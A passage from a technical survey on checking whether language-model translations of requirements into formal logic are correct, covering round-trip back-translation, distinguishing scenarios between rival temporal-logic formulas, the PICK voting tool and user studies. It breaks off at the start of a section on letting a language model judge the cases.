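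Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on 33 suitable programs from an existing dataset. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were faulty. In five of those, the description contradicted the contract's conditions on the input, and in the sixth, the contract was too weak.

### Comparing clause by clause

Liu and colleagues stop at the back-translation and compare it with the requirement in smaller pieces. A language model checks whether the back-translation contains every clause of the requirement and whether it adds anything, then gives a score from −1 (complete conflict) to +1 (complete match). The tool averages eight scores and accepts the formula if the average is at least 0.6.

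For example, a requirement about inserting an element into a Java list applies "if the index is valid". A new element can go at the end, so an index equal to the list's size is valid. One candidate formula required the index to be less than the size. The model identified the missing case, and the formula's average score of 0.525 was too low for acceptance.

The main dataset has 416 requirements for Java classes, with five candidate formulas for each. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the clause check accepted 99.2% of the correct candidates, and 88.1% of the candidates it accepted were correct. However, about 85% of the model's first candidates were correct before any check. If the other four were correct about as often, the check accepted more than three quarters of the wrong candidates.

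The complete tool did better, with 92.8% of its final formulas correct. But it also runs candidates against the program, and a simulated user who knows the right answer settles some of the remaining choices.

The check's leniency is partly deliberate. Its instructions allow small additions, such as explicit bounds, because a formula often has to state what the requirement leaves implicit. In the alarm example, a check that penalized every addition could wrongly prefer F3 to F2, because F2's back-translation mentions a one-step deadline that isn't in the requirement, while F3 adds no deadline.

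### Does a model repeat its own reading?

Round trips are attractive because they need no reference formula. One trip takes three model calls and a solver query, and all the queries on the Texas rules finished in under a second. Round trips also reveal unstable translations, as the low agreement before repair shows.

The main objection, which Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model may repeat its mistake. If the formalization drops one of a rule's conditions, the back-translation will probably omit it too, and the re-formalization will then reproduce the omission.

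Machine translation has the same problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. It also cites later work in which round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole translation systems but only weakly for single sentences. This is a serious limitation for an engineer, who needs to know whether one particular formula is right.

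Planted errors, like those in Clover's 240 faulty variants, can't settle the question, because a person chose them and the model might never have made them. In a more relevant test, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write both the program and the contract from the description, with 20 attempts for each of the 60 examples. GPT-4 produced at least one correct answer for 41 examples. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of them and never accepted an incorrect one. This counts against the objection, but the programs were simple, and Clover's six tests check more than a round trip does.

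The objection looks stronger on harder material. When Dai and colleagues used round trips to filter formulas for competitive programming problems, the filter accepted at least one formula on 52% of the tasks, but the models had produced a correct formula on only 13%.

*Mathesis* (2025) compared several checks with human judgments of mathematical statements in Lean, including some wrong ones that a model had written. Back-translation followed by a similarity check had an F1 score of 0.65, while a model that directly compared the original statement with its Lean version scored 0.85. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a method's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

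### Using different models

Amrollahi and colleagues tried using a different model for diagnosis. GPT had attributed the error to the formalization in 83% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, which meant redoing nearly everything each time. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did the rest, agreement after repair rose from 83% to 91% on traffic and from 79% to 95% on wildlife. The number of model calls per repair fell from about 15 to 8 on traffic and from 26 to 6 on wildlife. However, the researchers didn't test whether the resulting formulas were more often right.

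GPT often traced errors to the formalization largely because of the order of its instructions. When the researchers stopped telling it to check the steps in sequence, the share of its first diagnoses on the traffic rules that did so fell from 84% to 9%.

Amster and colleagues tested whether the back-translator and the judge should be different models. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge, using it as the back-translator too, instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered the score by at most 1.1 percentage points. But the judge was also given the formal statement, and most of the wrong statements contained planted errors, so the result is weak evidence about mistakes that a model makes itself.

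In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), Meek, Ge and colleagues also used two models to avoid shared blind spots when they audited three collections of mathematics that AI agents had formalized in Lean. DeepSeek V4 Pro translated each Lean statement back without seeing the original text, and gpt-oss-120b compared the result with the original. As a second check, DeepSeek compared the original directly with the Lean statement.

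The two checks rejected almost the same share of each collection: 40% and 42% of the first, 26% and 25% of the second, and 19% and 18% of the third. But they agreed on only 73–78% of statements. In the third collection, two checks that rejected statements at random at those rates would agree about 70% of the time. As in machine translation, the overall rejection rate looks more reliable than the verdict on any one statement.

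*ITPEval* (2026) reports round-trip translations using several formal languages, including Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Success rates varied widely between languages, but the test checked only whether each formal statement was well formed, not whether the two statements were equivalent. The paper presents the result as a source of hypotheses.

Using a different model for re-formalization would not by itself expose the missing deadline in the alarm example. Any competent model will produce F3 from an accurate back-translation, which allows the alarm to come in "some later" step. The other model could catch the omission only if it started from the requirement itself.

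## Which scenarios separate the right formula from plausible wrong ones?

A round trip compares a formula with a copy of itself, so F3 = G(p → F a) passes even though it has no deadline. Comparing F3 with a formula that means something else is more informative. A solver can then look for a distinguishing scenario, a behaviour that one formula allows and the other forbids. For F2 and F3, this could be a run in which the alarm comes two steps after the overrun. An expert who can't read either formula can still say whether the pump behaved acceptably in that run, and the answer rules out one of the two formulas.

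### Finding a run on which two formulas differ

As in a round trip, the solver compares formulas A and B by looking for a run that satisfies A ∧ ¬B and then for one that satisfies B ∧ ¬A. If A is F3 and B is F2 = G(p → (a ∨ X a)), the first query is

G(p → F a) ∧ F(p ∧ ¬a ∧ X ¬a)

In words, an alarm eventually follows every overrun, but at least one overrun gets no alarm in its own step or the next. The run {p}, { }, {a}, { } meets both conditions. The second query has no solution because every run that satisfies F2 also satisfies F3.

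Tools for temporal logic often use automata to find runs that satisfy one formula but not the other. An automaton reads a run one state at a time and accepts or rejects it. The tool turns each formula into an automaton, combines the two into a third that accepts exactly the runs that distinguish the formulas, and looks for a run it accepts. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes a free toolset whose website takes two LTL formulas and shows runs that distinguish them.

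*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a method for finite runs that mostly avoids building whole automata. After each step, the method rewrites each formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. The table shows this for F1 = G(p → a) and F3.

| Run so far | What remains of F1 | What remains of F3 | If the run ended here |
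|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | F1 | F3 | Both would hold |
| {p} | false | F a ∧ F3 | Both would fail |
| {p}, {a} | false | F3 | Only F3 would hold |

The search tries all one-step runs, then all two-step runs, and so on. It therefore returns one of the shortest distinguishing runs.

These searches work only in logics with certain properties. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) lists what its tool, PICK, needs. The language must allow negation and intersection so that the tool can express "allowed by A but not by B". A program must also be able to decide whether two formulas are equivalent, and to generate examples of what a formula allows. LTL and regular expressions (patterns for text) qualify. Access-control policies qualify once the number of users and files is limited. The database language SQL does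 not qualify, because no algorithm can always decide whether one query's results contain another's.

People can judge a SQL query's output only by checking it against the database, which is difficult if the database is large, whereas a run of the pump contains everything the expert needs. Scenarios for formulas about data can be just as small. Liu and colleagues use a single set of input values to choose between two formulas for inserting an element into a Java list. The inserted element is null, the case that the back-translation left out, and the user decides whether the intended requirement allows null.

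### Scenarios that people write

Engineers were checking requirements against scenarios before tools could generate scenarios from rival formulas. In 2007 the European Railway Agency asked for a method of validating the European Train Control System specifications, and Cimatti and colleagues developed one that includes a scenario compatibility check. Someone writes a scenario as a formula, and a solver tests whether it can be true together with the requirements. If it can't, the requirements forbid the scenario, and the tool can report a smallest set of conflicting formulas.

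The scenario can be a partial run. For the pump, S could specify only that an overrun occurs and the alarm comes one step later. The solver then tries to fill in the rest. With F1 it finds no solution, so an expert who considers this behaviour acceptable can see that F1 is too strong.

Cimatti and colleagues test whether requirements are too weak by checking that the requirements imply a property the expert is sure of. If the property is "every alarm comes within one step", the solver looks for a run that satisfies F3 but violates the property, and it finds a late alarm. But an expert who writes down this property is already thinking about deadlines, so the check is much less help to one who has never considered a late alarm.

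Railway and manufacturing experts gave positive feedback on the method at a workshop and training courses, but this feedback does not show how many errors the method finds. The method's logic includes continuous quantities such as a train's position, so the search for a run can also end without an answer.

A language model can also write scenarios. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) studied tests that a model derives from a requirement's text, independently of any formula. These tests can eliminate some wrong formulas, but several formulas with different meanings may pass them all. Distinguishing scenarios can then separate the remaining formulas.

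### Where the rivals come from

A distinguishing scenario requires at least two formulas, but an engineer often has only one. The simplest way to get more is syntactic mutation, which produces a mutant by making one small change to the formula without regard to its meaning. The table shows four mutants of F3, with the trigger p written out as b ∧ v (bolus active and volume above 400 mL).

| Change to F3 | Mutant | A run on which they differ | Which formula allows it |
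|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the G | (b ∧ v) → F a, which is F5 | The pump starts idle, and a later overrun brings no alarm | The mutant |
| Swap F for X | G((b ∧ v) → X a) | The alarm is on during a one-step overrun and off afterwards | F3 |
| Raise the limit to 500 mL | G((b ∧ volume > 500) → F a) | A bolus is active at 450 mL, and no alarm ever comes | The mutant |
| Change ∧ to ∨ | G((b ∨ v) → F a) | A bolus of 5 mL brings no alarm | F3 |

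The expert would reject the runs in the first and third rows and accept the other two. F3 therefore beats all four rivals, although it is the wrong formula.

When comparing F3 with the X mutant, the solver could instead have returned the run {p}, { }, {a}, { }, which F3 allows and the mutant does not. The expert would reject this run because the alarm comes too late, and that would eliminate F3. A wrong rival can therefore still expose an error in the formula it is compared with, if the solver happens to return a run that shows it.

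Many syntactic mutants are too implausible to be worth an expert's time. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that requires a headlight to come on, at once or later, whenever the engine is on. This example has the same form as F3. A random change to its formula could produce G(e ∧ F h), but hardly anyone would read the sentence that way, because G(e ∧ F h) requires the engine to be always on.

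Their program, the LTL Tutor, instead builds wrong answers from the misconceptions that earlier surveys documented. One rule drops a G, and another drops an F. Applied to F3, they produce F5 and F1. Other rules swap G and F, reverse the two sides of an "until", or move brackets.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions, 23% of them wrongly. The missing G accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception. This supports making F5 one of the first rivals to try. However, the tutor builds its wrong options from the catalogue, so the figures can't show how often people make mistakes that aren't in it.

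The rules are also inconvenient for validation because they turn right formulas into wrong ones. That suits a tutor, but an engineer who has written a wrong formula needs to get back to the right one. An engineer with F5 needs a rule that adds a G. Getting from F3 to F2 is harder. One of the tutor's rules replaces X with F, which turns a ∨ X a into a ∨ F a. Since a ∨ F a means the same as F a, the rule turns F2 into F3. But if a tool applies the rule in reverse to F3 as written, it replaces F a with X a and produces the X mutant. It produces F2 only if someone first rewrites F a as a ∨ F a.

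Automatic repair tools are another source of rival formulas. The tool in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) changes randomly chosen assumptions and guarantees, and combines parts of different specifications. Such tools are useful here because the same fault can often be repaired in more than one way.

*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) describes a building where only researchers may enter a secure laboratory. The faulty rule requires every employee to own a key that does not open the laboratory, but it doesn't stop the employee from owning a second key that does. The paper lists four repairs that make the building provably secure, including one that forbids employees to own any keys.

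An engineer can get rival formulas directly from language models by asking several models to formalize the requirement or asking one model repeatedly. *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing*, a later revision of Cunha and Macedo's paper, gives an example in which GPT-5.2 formalized the requirement "a professor cannot teach colleagues". It produced nine formulas with six different meanings, because "colleagues" could mean, for example, all other professors, people who work on the same project, or professors who teach a course together.

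A model may also miss a reasonable interpretation. In *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), the researchers gave ChatGPT five sentences whose grammar allows more than one interpretation. It found every interpretation they had identified for three sentences but missed at least one for each of the other two.

Roy and Huang's approach is the most thorough. It considers every formula up to a given size, except some obviously redundant ones, which gave up to 5.1 million candidates in their experiments. The tool first asked about ten sample runs, then compared its current best formula with the remaining candidates. Each answer removes every formula that disagrees with it, so when any run was possible, the tool needed only 6.2 more answers on average to identify the right formula.

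Their simulated expert never made a mistake, and they gave the tool the right formula's size to within one symbol. They also tried to identify only formulas of up to seven symbols, which is restrictive. F2 already has seven, and the same requirement with a deadline of ten steps instead of one, written with X in the same style, would take 34 symbols.

### Rivals that mean the same

Some mutants are equivalent to the original. If the pump records volume in whole millilitres, changing "> 400" to "≥ 401" makes no difference. Equivalent mutants are a nuisance in software testing because no algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave identically. For LTL, a solver can determine whether two formulas are equivalent, so a tool can discard equivalent mutants without asking the expert. PICK keeps equivalent versions of a formula together, since the user may find one easier to read.

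An equivalent mutant can indicate a problem in the requirements themselves. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses mutants to detect vacuity in a set of requirements. If replacing part of a requirement with "false" doesn't change the meaning of the whole set, that part has no effect.

Whether two formulas count as equivalent also depends on which runs are used to compare them. Roy and Huang can restrict their tool to runs that are possible in a given environment, so the expert doesn't have to judge impossible behaviour. This reduced the average number of additional questions to 2.5. But in a pump that always stops at 350 mL, all five alarm formulas agree on every possible run. The expert would get no questions about the deadline, and the engineer might keep F3 and reuse it in a larger pump.

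A limit on the length of runs has a similar effect. Cunha and Macedo's tool represents an infinite run as a short sequence of states that ends in a loop. If the sequence has at most three states, any alarm that comes at all comes within two steps of the overrun, so the tool could not distinguish a ten-step deadline from no deadline.

### Four runs for five formulas

The table below shows one run for each neighbouring pair of alarm formulas. As before, the last state repeats forever.

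| Run | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | The expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 = {p}, {a}, { } | forbids | allows | allows | allows | allows | accepts |
| t2 = {p}, { }, {a}, { } | forbids | forbids | allows | allows | allows | rejects |
| t3 = {a}, {p}, { } | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows | allows | rejects |
| t4 = { }, {p}, { } | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows | rejects |

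The alarm comes one step late in t1, two steps late in t2, only before the overrun in t3, and never in t4. The expert's four answers match only the F2 column.

Cunha and Macedo proved that if N formulas all differ in meaning, the smallest set of scenarios that separates every pair contains at least log₂ N and at most N − 1 scenarios.

The lower limit follows from counting. k scenarios give only 2^k possible patterns of "allows" and "forbids", and each formula needs its own pattern. The upper limit follows from splitting the formulas into groups. Any scenario on which some of the formulas disagree splits them into two groups, and each group can be split in the same way until every formula is alone. Each split adds one group, so it takes N − 1 splits to get from one group to N.

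For the five alarm formulas, the lower limit is 3 runs (log₂ 5 is about 2.3) and the upper limit is 4. A set chosen in advance must contain four runs, whichever runs the solver finds, because each formula allows everything that the stricter ones allow. If the formulas are listed from strictest to loosest, each run can divide the list at only one point, between the formulas that forbid it and those that allow it. Separating all five formulas requires a division at each of the four points in the list.

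If the tool can use each answer to choose the next question, it needs to ask at most three. It starts near the middle with t2. The expert rejects t2, which leaves F1 and F2, and then accepts t1, which leaves only F2. Another expert might accept t2, which leaves F3, F4 and F5. The tool would then ask about t3 and, if the expert accepted that too, about t4.

Formulas that overlap in more varied ways can need fewer scenarios. Three scenarios are enough to distinguish the six meanings of "a professor cannot teach colleagues". In one, a professor teaches a course with a second professor and also teaches a course in which the second professor is enrolled. A university administrator could judge this case without seeing any of the formulas.

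### Choosing the scenarios in advance

Choosing each question based on the previous answer saves effort, but the expert then has to work with the tool one question at a time. Cunha and Macedo's 2025 paper gives two algorithms for preparing all the questions in advance, so that an expert can go through them later or several experts can share them.

The faster algorithm follows the proof of the upper limit:

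1. Put all the candidate formulas in one group.
2. Take a group with more than one formula. Check whether a scenario from an earlier split also divides this group.
3. If none does, ask a solver for a scenario that at least one formula in the group allows and at least one forbids.
4. Split the group, and repeat until every formula is alone.

Reusing scenarios in step 2 often keeps the set well below N − 1, although it may not be the smallest possible.

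The other algorithm uses one calculation to find a smallest set of scenarios that separates every pair of formulas. It reserves space for N − 1 scenarios. The hard conditions, which the solver must satisfy, require each pair to be separated by at least one selected scenario. Each soft condition requires one of the reserved scenarios to be left unselected, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can.

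The algorithms were tested on 28 requirements from modelling exercises. For each requirement, the candidates were the instructor's correct formula and the most common wrong formulas students submitted. The table gives average set sizes from the revised paper for cases in which an exact method finished.

| Candidates | Limits from the theorem | Smallest set | Set from the faster algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
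| 4 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 4 to 15 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 28 | 5 to 27 | 8.7 | 14.2 |

The faster algorithm handled every set of candidates in under half a second, including 32 sets of temporal formulas. With 28 candidates, the exact algorithm finished only 15 of 28 sets within a minute. It did worse on the temporal sets, finishing 9 of 32, because it must encode a separate run for every reserved place.

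The revised paper adds another exact method, which lists every way a scenario can divide the candidates and then picks the smallest sufficient selection. This method finished 31 of the 32 temporal sets, none of which had more than 16 candidates.

There is little reason to choose between preparing a set of scenarios in advance and asking guided questions, because a tool can pick each question from the prepared set and stop when one formula remains. The revised paper includes a variant of the faster algorithm that splits each group as evenly as possible. With the sets this variant produced, guided review took an average of 4.16 answers on the static models, almost exactly the theoretical minimum.

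These results count scenarios, not the effort of judging them. Fourteen simple runs may take an expert less time than nine confusing ones.

### Allowing for mistaken answers

The algorithms above assume that every answer is correct. If the pump expert accepts t2 by accident, F2 is gone for good. Prasad and colleagues designed PICK to tolerate such slips by making the user's answers count as votes:

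- If the user accepts a scenario, every candidate that allows it gets an upvote, and every candidate that forbids it gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects a scenario, every candidate that allows it gets a downvote. The others get nothing.
- Two downvotes remove a candidate.
- To win, the last remaining candidate needs at least one upvote.

A rejection gives no candidate credit, so a formula can't win merely because the user disliked everything else. For instance, an alarm formula that forbids every run would be consistent with every rejection but would never receive an upvote.

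PICK shows scenarios in pairs to make their differences easier to see. Two pairs could settle the alarm example as follows.

| Run | The expert | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 = {p}, {a}, { } | accepts | F2, F3, F4, F5 | F1 |
| t2 = {p}, { }, {a}, { } | rejects | none | F3, F4, F5 |
| { }, {p}, {a}, { } | accepts | F2, F3, F4, F5 | F1 (removed) |
| {p}, { }, { }, {a}, { } | rejects | none | F3, F4, F5 (removed) |

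F2 wins with two upvotes and no downvotes. Protecting against a single mistake required the expert to answer four questions instead of two.

Prasad and colleagues chose the threshold after trials in which one downvote removed a candidate and many participants eliminated every candidate. Users can raise or lower the threshold, and PICK lowers it automatically when two candidates differ on too few scenarios. For example, the patterns a* (any number of a's, including none) and a+ (at least one a) differ only on the empty text, so no second scenario could separate them.

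Users can mark a scenario as "unsure", change earlier answers and add scenarios of their own. If they eliminate every candidate, they can reword the requirement and ask the language model for new formulas. PICK then applies their earlier answers to the new formulas.

PICK also asks the language model to suggest scenarios, because those that separate formulas best are not always the easiest to judge. The date 10-10-2012 might separate two patterns well, but it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. The model might suggest 22-04-2012, where the day must come first.

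### When the right formula is missing

Distinguishing scenarios compare the candidates with one another, so they may not show that all the candidates are wrong. Suppose nobody has proposed F2, and the tool must choose among F1, F3, F4 and F5. It needs t3 and t4 for the last two boundaries in the list, but only one of t1 and t2, because both separate F1 from F3. The outcome depends on which one it picks.

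| Runs shown | The expert's answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| t1, t3, t4 | accept, reject, reject | F3 |
| t2, t3, t4 | reject, reject, reject | F1 |
| t1, t2, t3, t4 | accept, reject, reject, reject | nothing |

In the first two rows, the expert answers every question correctly but still gets a wrong formula. Only the third row reveals the problem, and it includes a run that the tool did not need for separating the candidates.

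A preference for short runs makes this worse. The progression table showed that {p}, {a} is a shortest run on which F1 and F3 differ. In every other separating run of that length, the alarm is also exactly one step late. The expert accepts such a run, which rules out F1 and leaves F3. A tool that always shows the shortest run would therefore select F3, the formula without a deadline.

Cunha and Macedo point out a related risk, that a small set of scenarios may not reveal that the right formula is missing from the candidates. The risk is greatest with exactly log₂ N scenarios, because every possible pattern of answers then matches one of the N candidates. For example, two scenarios separate the four repairs for the secure laboratory, so any pair of answers selects a repair, even if the owner wants none of them.

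An expert using PICK answers more questions, but PICK treats a single objection as a possible slip, so a formula can win despite a correct objection. Suppose the expert accepts t1, rejects t2, accepts { }, {p}, {a}, { } and rejects t3. F1, F4 and F5 then have two downvotes each. F3 wins because it has two upvotes and only one downvote, even though the expert was right to object to its late alarm in t2. An engineer can guard against this by checking the answers that contradict the winning formula before accepting it.

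Language models do not reliably include the right formula. ChatGPT missed readings of two of the five ambiguous sentences, and Mendoza and colleagues warn that such models often translate requirements incorrectly. Roy and Huang's enumeration includes the right formula only if that formula is small enough.

One remedy is to keep questioning the expert after only one candidate formula remains. Prasad and colleagues suggest showing further scenarios that that formula allows and others that it forbids. F3 allows many scenarios with late alarms, and the expert would reject the first one shown.

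Roy and Huang's tool can draw P new runs at random for the expert to judge. If the formula agrees with the expert on all of them, then with confidence 1 − δ it disagrees with the expert on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of runs drawn this way. For example, thirty correct predictions give 95% confidence that the formula is wrong on at most about 10% of such runs.

That guarantee is weak for rare events. If only 1% of the runs contained a late alarm and F3 were wrong only about those, it would still pass thirty random checks about 74% of the time. An expert who thought to add one late-alarm run by hand would expose the error.

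## Do people judge scenarios more accurately than formulas?

Distinguishing scenarios are useful only if people judge them correctly. Prasad and colleagues tested this in three user studies of PICK, which shows scenarios in pairs and counts each answer as a vote on the candidate formulas. They recruited people with programming experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and put 50 in each condition.

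In the studies of regular expressions and access-control policies, all participants read a description in plain English. A control group then chose a formula from a list of candidates or answered that none was right. Two other groups judged scenarios; one could see the list and the other could not. The table shows how many people in each group reached the right result. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

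| Task | Chose from the list | Judged scenarios, list visible | Judged scenarios, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

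People who judged scenarios did better on every task, though sometimes only slightly. The gain was largest on the first task, which asked for words of at least two letters with a b in every even position. In the control group, 19 of the 50 people chose an expression that looks right but accepts only words with an even number of letters. Someone who has to judge the word "aba" is much more likely to notice the problem. Even among the 13 people in the control group who reported using such expressions regularly, nobody got both this task and the dates task right.

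On the dates task, the right result was to eliminate every candidate. Careless answers also tend to eliminate everything, so this task may make PICK look more accurate than it is. In the policy study, the right policy was always available, but people who judged scenarios were two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with no policy. Ending up with no policy is a fairly safe way to fail because the user knows that something is wrong, whereas control participants who failed usually ended up with a subtly wrong policy.

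Showing the list made no significant difference to accuracy on any task. This suggests that experts who can't read formulas can do without it, although groups of 50 may be too small to detect a moderate effect. Still, 44 of 50 participants in each scenario group rated the idea of seeing the candidates as useful.

### Novices and temporal logic

*Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, describes a test with 50 crowdworkers who had "essentially no knowledge of LTL". The crowdworkers judged runs of a panel with three coloured lights and never saw a formula. The researchers compared them with trained people who had written formulas for the same three sentences in two earlier surveys. The crowdworkers' judgments led to the right formula in 56.0% of cases (84 of 150), while the trained groups wrote it in 43.3% (104 of 240) and 44.0% (59 of 134).

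These figures don't show that novices understand runs better than trained people do. The trained people had to write a formula from scratch, whereas PICK gave the novices three, seven or nine candidates that always included the right one. Picking at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time. A fairer test would have had trained people choose from the same lists or judge the same runs.

The comparison also assumes that somebody can supply the right candidate. If it had been on the list only 80% of the time, the novices' 56% would have dropped to about 45%, roughly level with the trained groups. The wrong candidates were difficult, though, because the researchers took them from the trained people's answers.

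The novices' lead came mainly from one sentence, which said that the red light is on in exactly one state. The differences for the other two sentences were not significant. One of those two had the same form as F3 = G(p → F a), and its alternatives included a version without the G, like F5.

Novices who reached the right formula needed a median of 8 judgments with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. Across all participants, the medians were 8, 10 and 13. A candidate needed four upvotes to win in these studies, so a tool that required fewer upvotes might need fewer judgments.

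The studies report how many people ended with the right formula. This is a stricter measure than accuracy on single scenarios, because two mistakes are enough to eliminate the right formula. If someone judges each scenario correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, they would make at most one mistake over 14 scenarios only about 58% of the time. At 95% accuracy per scenario, that rises to about 85%. A success rate of 56% is therefore compatible with fairly good judgment of individual scenarios.

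### Multiple-choice questions

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choose, Don't Label* against asking people to label examples. They point out that the example that best separates the candidates can be tedious to label, and that a tool that compares candidates only on a fixed set of examples may miss differences on other examples. With their tool, Socrates, people read a description of a situation and say what should happen in it.

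In their main example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She supplies one edited photo, but it also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling, and another that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. A labelling tool might now show her a crowded photo and ask her to mark each face. Socrates instead describes a photo of three people:

- Alice, who is blonde and smiling
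- X, who is smiling but not blonde
- Y, who is blonde but not smiling

It then asks who should stay unblurred: only Alice, Alice and X, Alice and Y, or none of these. Each answer rules out the programs that would behave differently.

A question consists of a condition φ on the input and several possible results ψ₁, …, ψₖ. Every candidate program must fit exactly one result. A question scores well if even its least helpful answer eliminates many candidates, and it loses points for complexity. If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ contains those that fit result i, every answer eliminates at least a fraction 1 − maxᵢ |Hᵢ|/|H| of the candidates.

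To try the same idea on the alarm, suppose the pump starts idle, its alarm beeps once during a self-test, and an overrun follows later. When must the alarm sound again?

| Answer | Formulas that fit |
|---|---|
| In the same step as the overrun | F1 |
| In that step or the next | F2 |
| At any time from then on | F3 |
| It need not sound again | F4, F5 |

The largest group contains two of the five formulas, so any answer eliminates at least 60% of them. The question also makes the expert think about the deadline. If F2 were missing, the expert could see that no answer fits, whereas judging a series of separate runs might lead them to F1 or F3 without any warning.

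Barnaby and colleagues tested the approach with 18 computer science students, who answered both kinds of question.

| Domain | Multiple choice | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

Answering a multiple-choice question took 48 seconds on average, and labelling took 56. The difference was significant only for tables, where labelling meant typing out a whole table.

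This doesn't show that multiple choice would beat PICK. Labelling here meant working out the correct output, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a finished scenario. Guessing also helps more when there are at most four answers to choose from.

Socrates found the right program in every automated benchmark, but a simulated user who never made mistakes answered its questions. A single wrong answer from a real user would rule out the right program. If users answered each question with 88.5% accuracy and their mistakes were independent, about 61% of them would answer four questions correctly. A language model also translates each logical question into English, and its wording could blur the difference between two answers.

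### What makes a scenario hard to judge

A long formula can produce short scenarios. An access-control request specifies one person, one action and one resource, however large the policy grows. Runs of two or three states can distinguish even fairly long LTL formulas. But Prasad and colleagues cite a system called APEL, whose users struggled to judge database query results, even from small databases, when they had to do calculations.

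The notation used to show a scenario can also confuse people. In one survey, Greenman and colleagues wrote the runs as text, with a set of letters for each state, and found clear signs of confusion about this notation in 13 responses. In later rounds they drew the states as pictures.

Unrealistic scenarios cause a different problem. A solver is constrained only by the formulas, so it may return a run in which the infused volume jumps from 0 to 401 mL and back to 0. An expert might reject this run because volumes don't behave that way, even if the alarm sounds at the right time. The tool would then count the rejection against formulas that handle the alarm correctly. Asking experts why they rejected each run would help prevent this.

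Some scenarios are hard because the expert has never thought about the case. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a review of an airline's refund policy that found such gaps. It was unclear, for instance, what should happen if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it, or whether a passenger whose flight leaves five hours late can get a refund after taking the flight. A reviewer can't find the answers in the policy, so someone has to decide.

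Judging cases can change the requirement. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool that helps instructors check AI-written feedback on programming exercises. The tool infers a rule from an instructor's edit and applies it to other students' work. Instructors repeatedly revised these rules after seeing the results on new submissions, so their first example only partly specified what they wanted.

Fatigue is a concern, but evidence about it is limited. Prasad and colleagues warn that many questions, even simple ones, can exhaust people and cause errors, but they don't report how accuracy changed during a session. Barnaby and colleagues kept sessions under 45 minutes to limit fatigue, so their results provide little evidence about longer reviews.

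### When an expert's answers conflict

An expert may also give different answers to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 cases per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some cases repeated in every session.

In the second of the two studies, 82 participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three cases that almost everyone agreed about, but only 86–88% of the time on three controversial cases. People changed their minds more often when cases were difficult and responses took longer. Few of these changes looked like accidental clicks, because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

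These were moral choices by members of the public, so the percentages may not apply to engineers. Still, people's answers to the easy cases stayed stable through hundreds of judgments, although the researchers discarded sessions where a participant failed an attention check. People also wavered most on cases where they disagreed with one another. If a pump expert hesitates over a scenario, it is probably worth showing it to a second expert.

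Suppose the expert accepts an alarm that is two steps late on Monday but rejects the same alarm on Thursday. A majority vote would hide the most useful finding, that nobody has settled the deadline. The engineer should ask what changed. The expert may have been picturing a different drug each time, in which case the requirement needs a condition that none of the five formulas contains.

Answers to different scenarios can conflict too. If the expert accepts a delay of two steps but rejects a delay of one, no ordinary deadline fits both answers. PICK may then eliminate every candidate, which at least reveals a problem. But it avoids repeating scenarios while new ones are available, so it has little chance to distinguish a mistake from real indecision. Repeating a few scenarios would require only a few extra answers from the expert.

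Other methods tolerate mistakes less well. *CEDAR* (2026) describes a system that learns rules for a Minecraft agent, such as "mining only at night", from four to eight counterexamples per rule, all supplied by one of the researchers. The paper acknowledges that a wrong counterexample can teach the system the wrong rule, and that the study could not measure disagreement between people with only one person.

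### Letting a language model judge the cases

A language model doesn't get tired, so it is tempting to let it replace the expert. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, do this with a method called semantic self-verification:

1. A language model formalizes each constraint in a logic puzzle.
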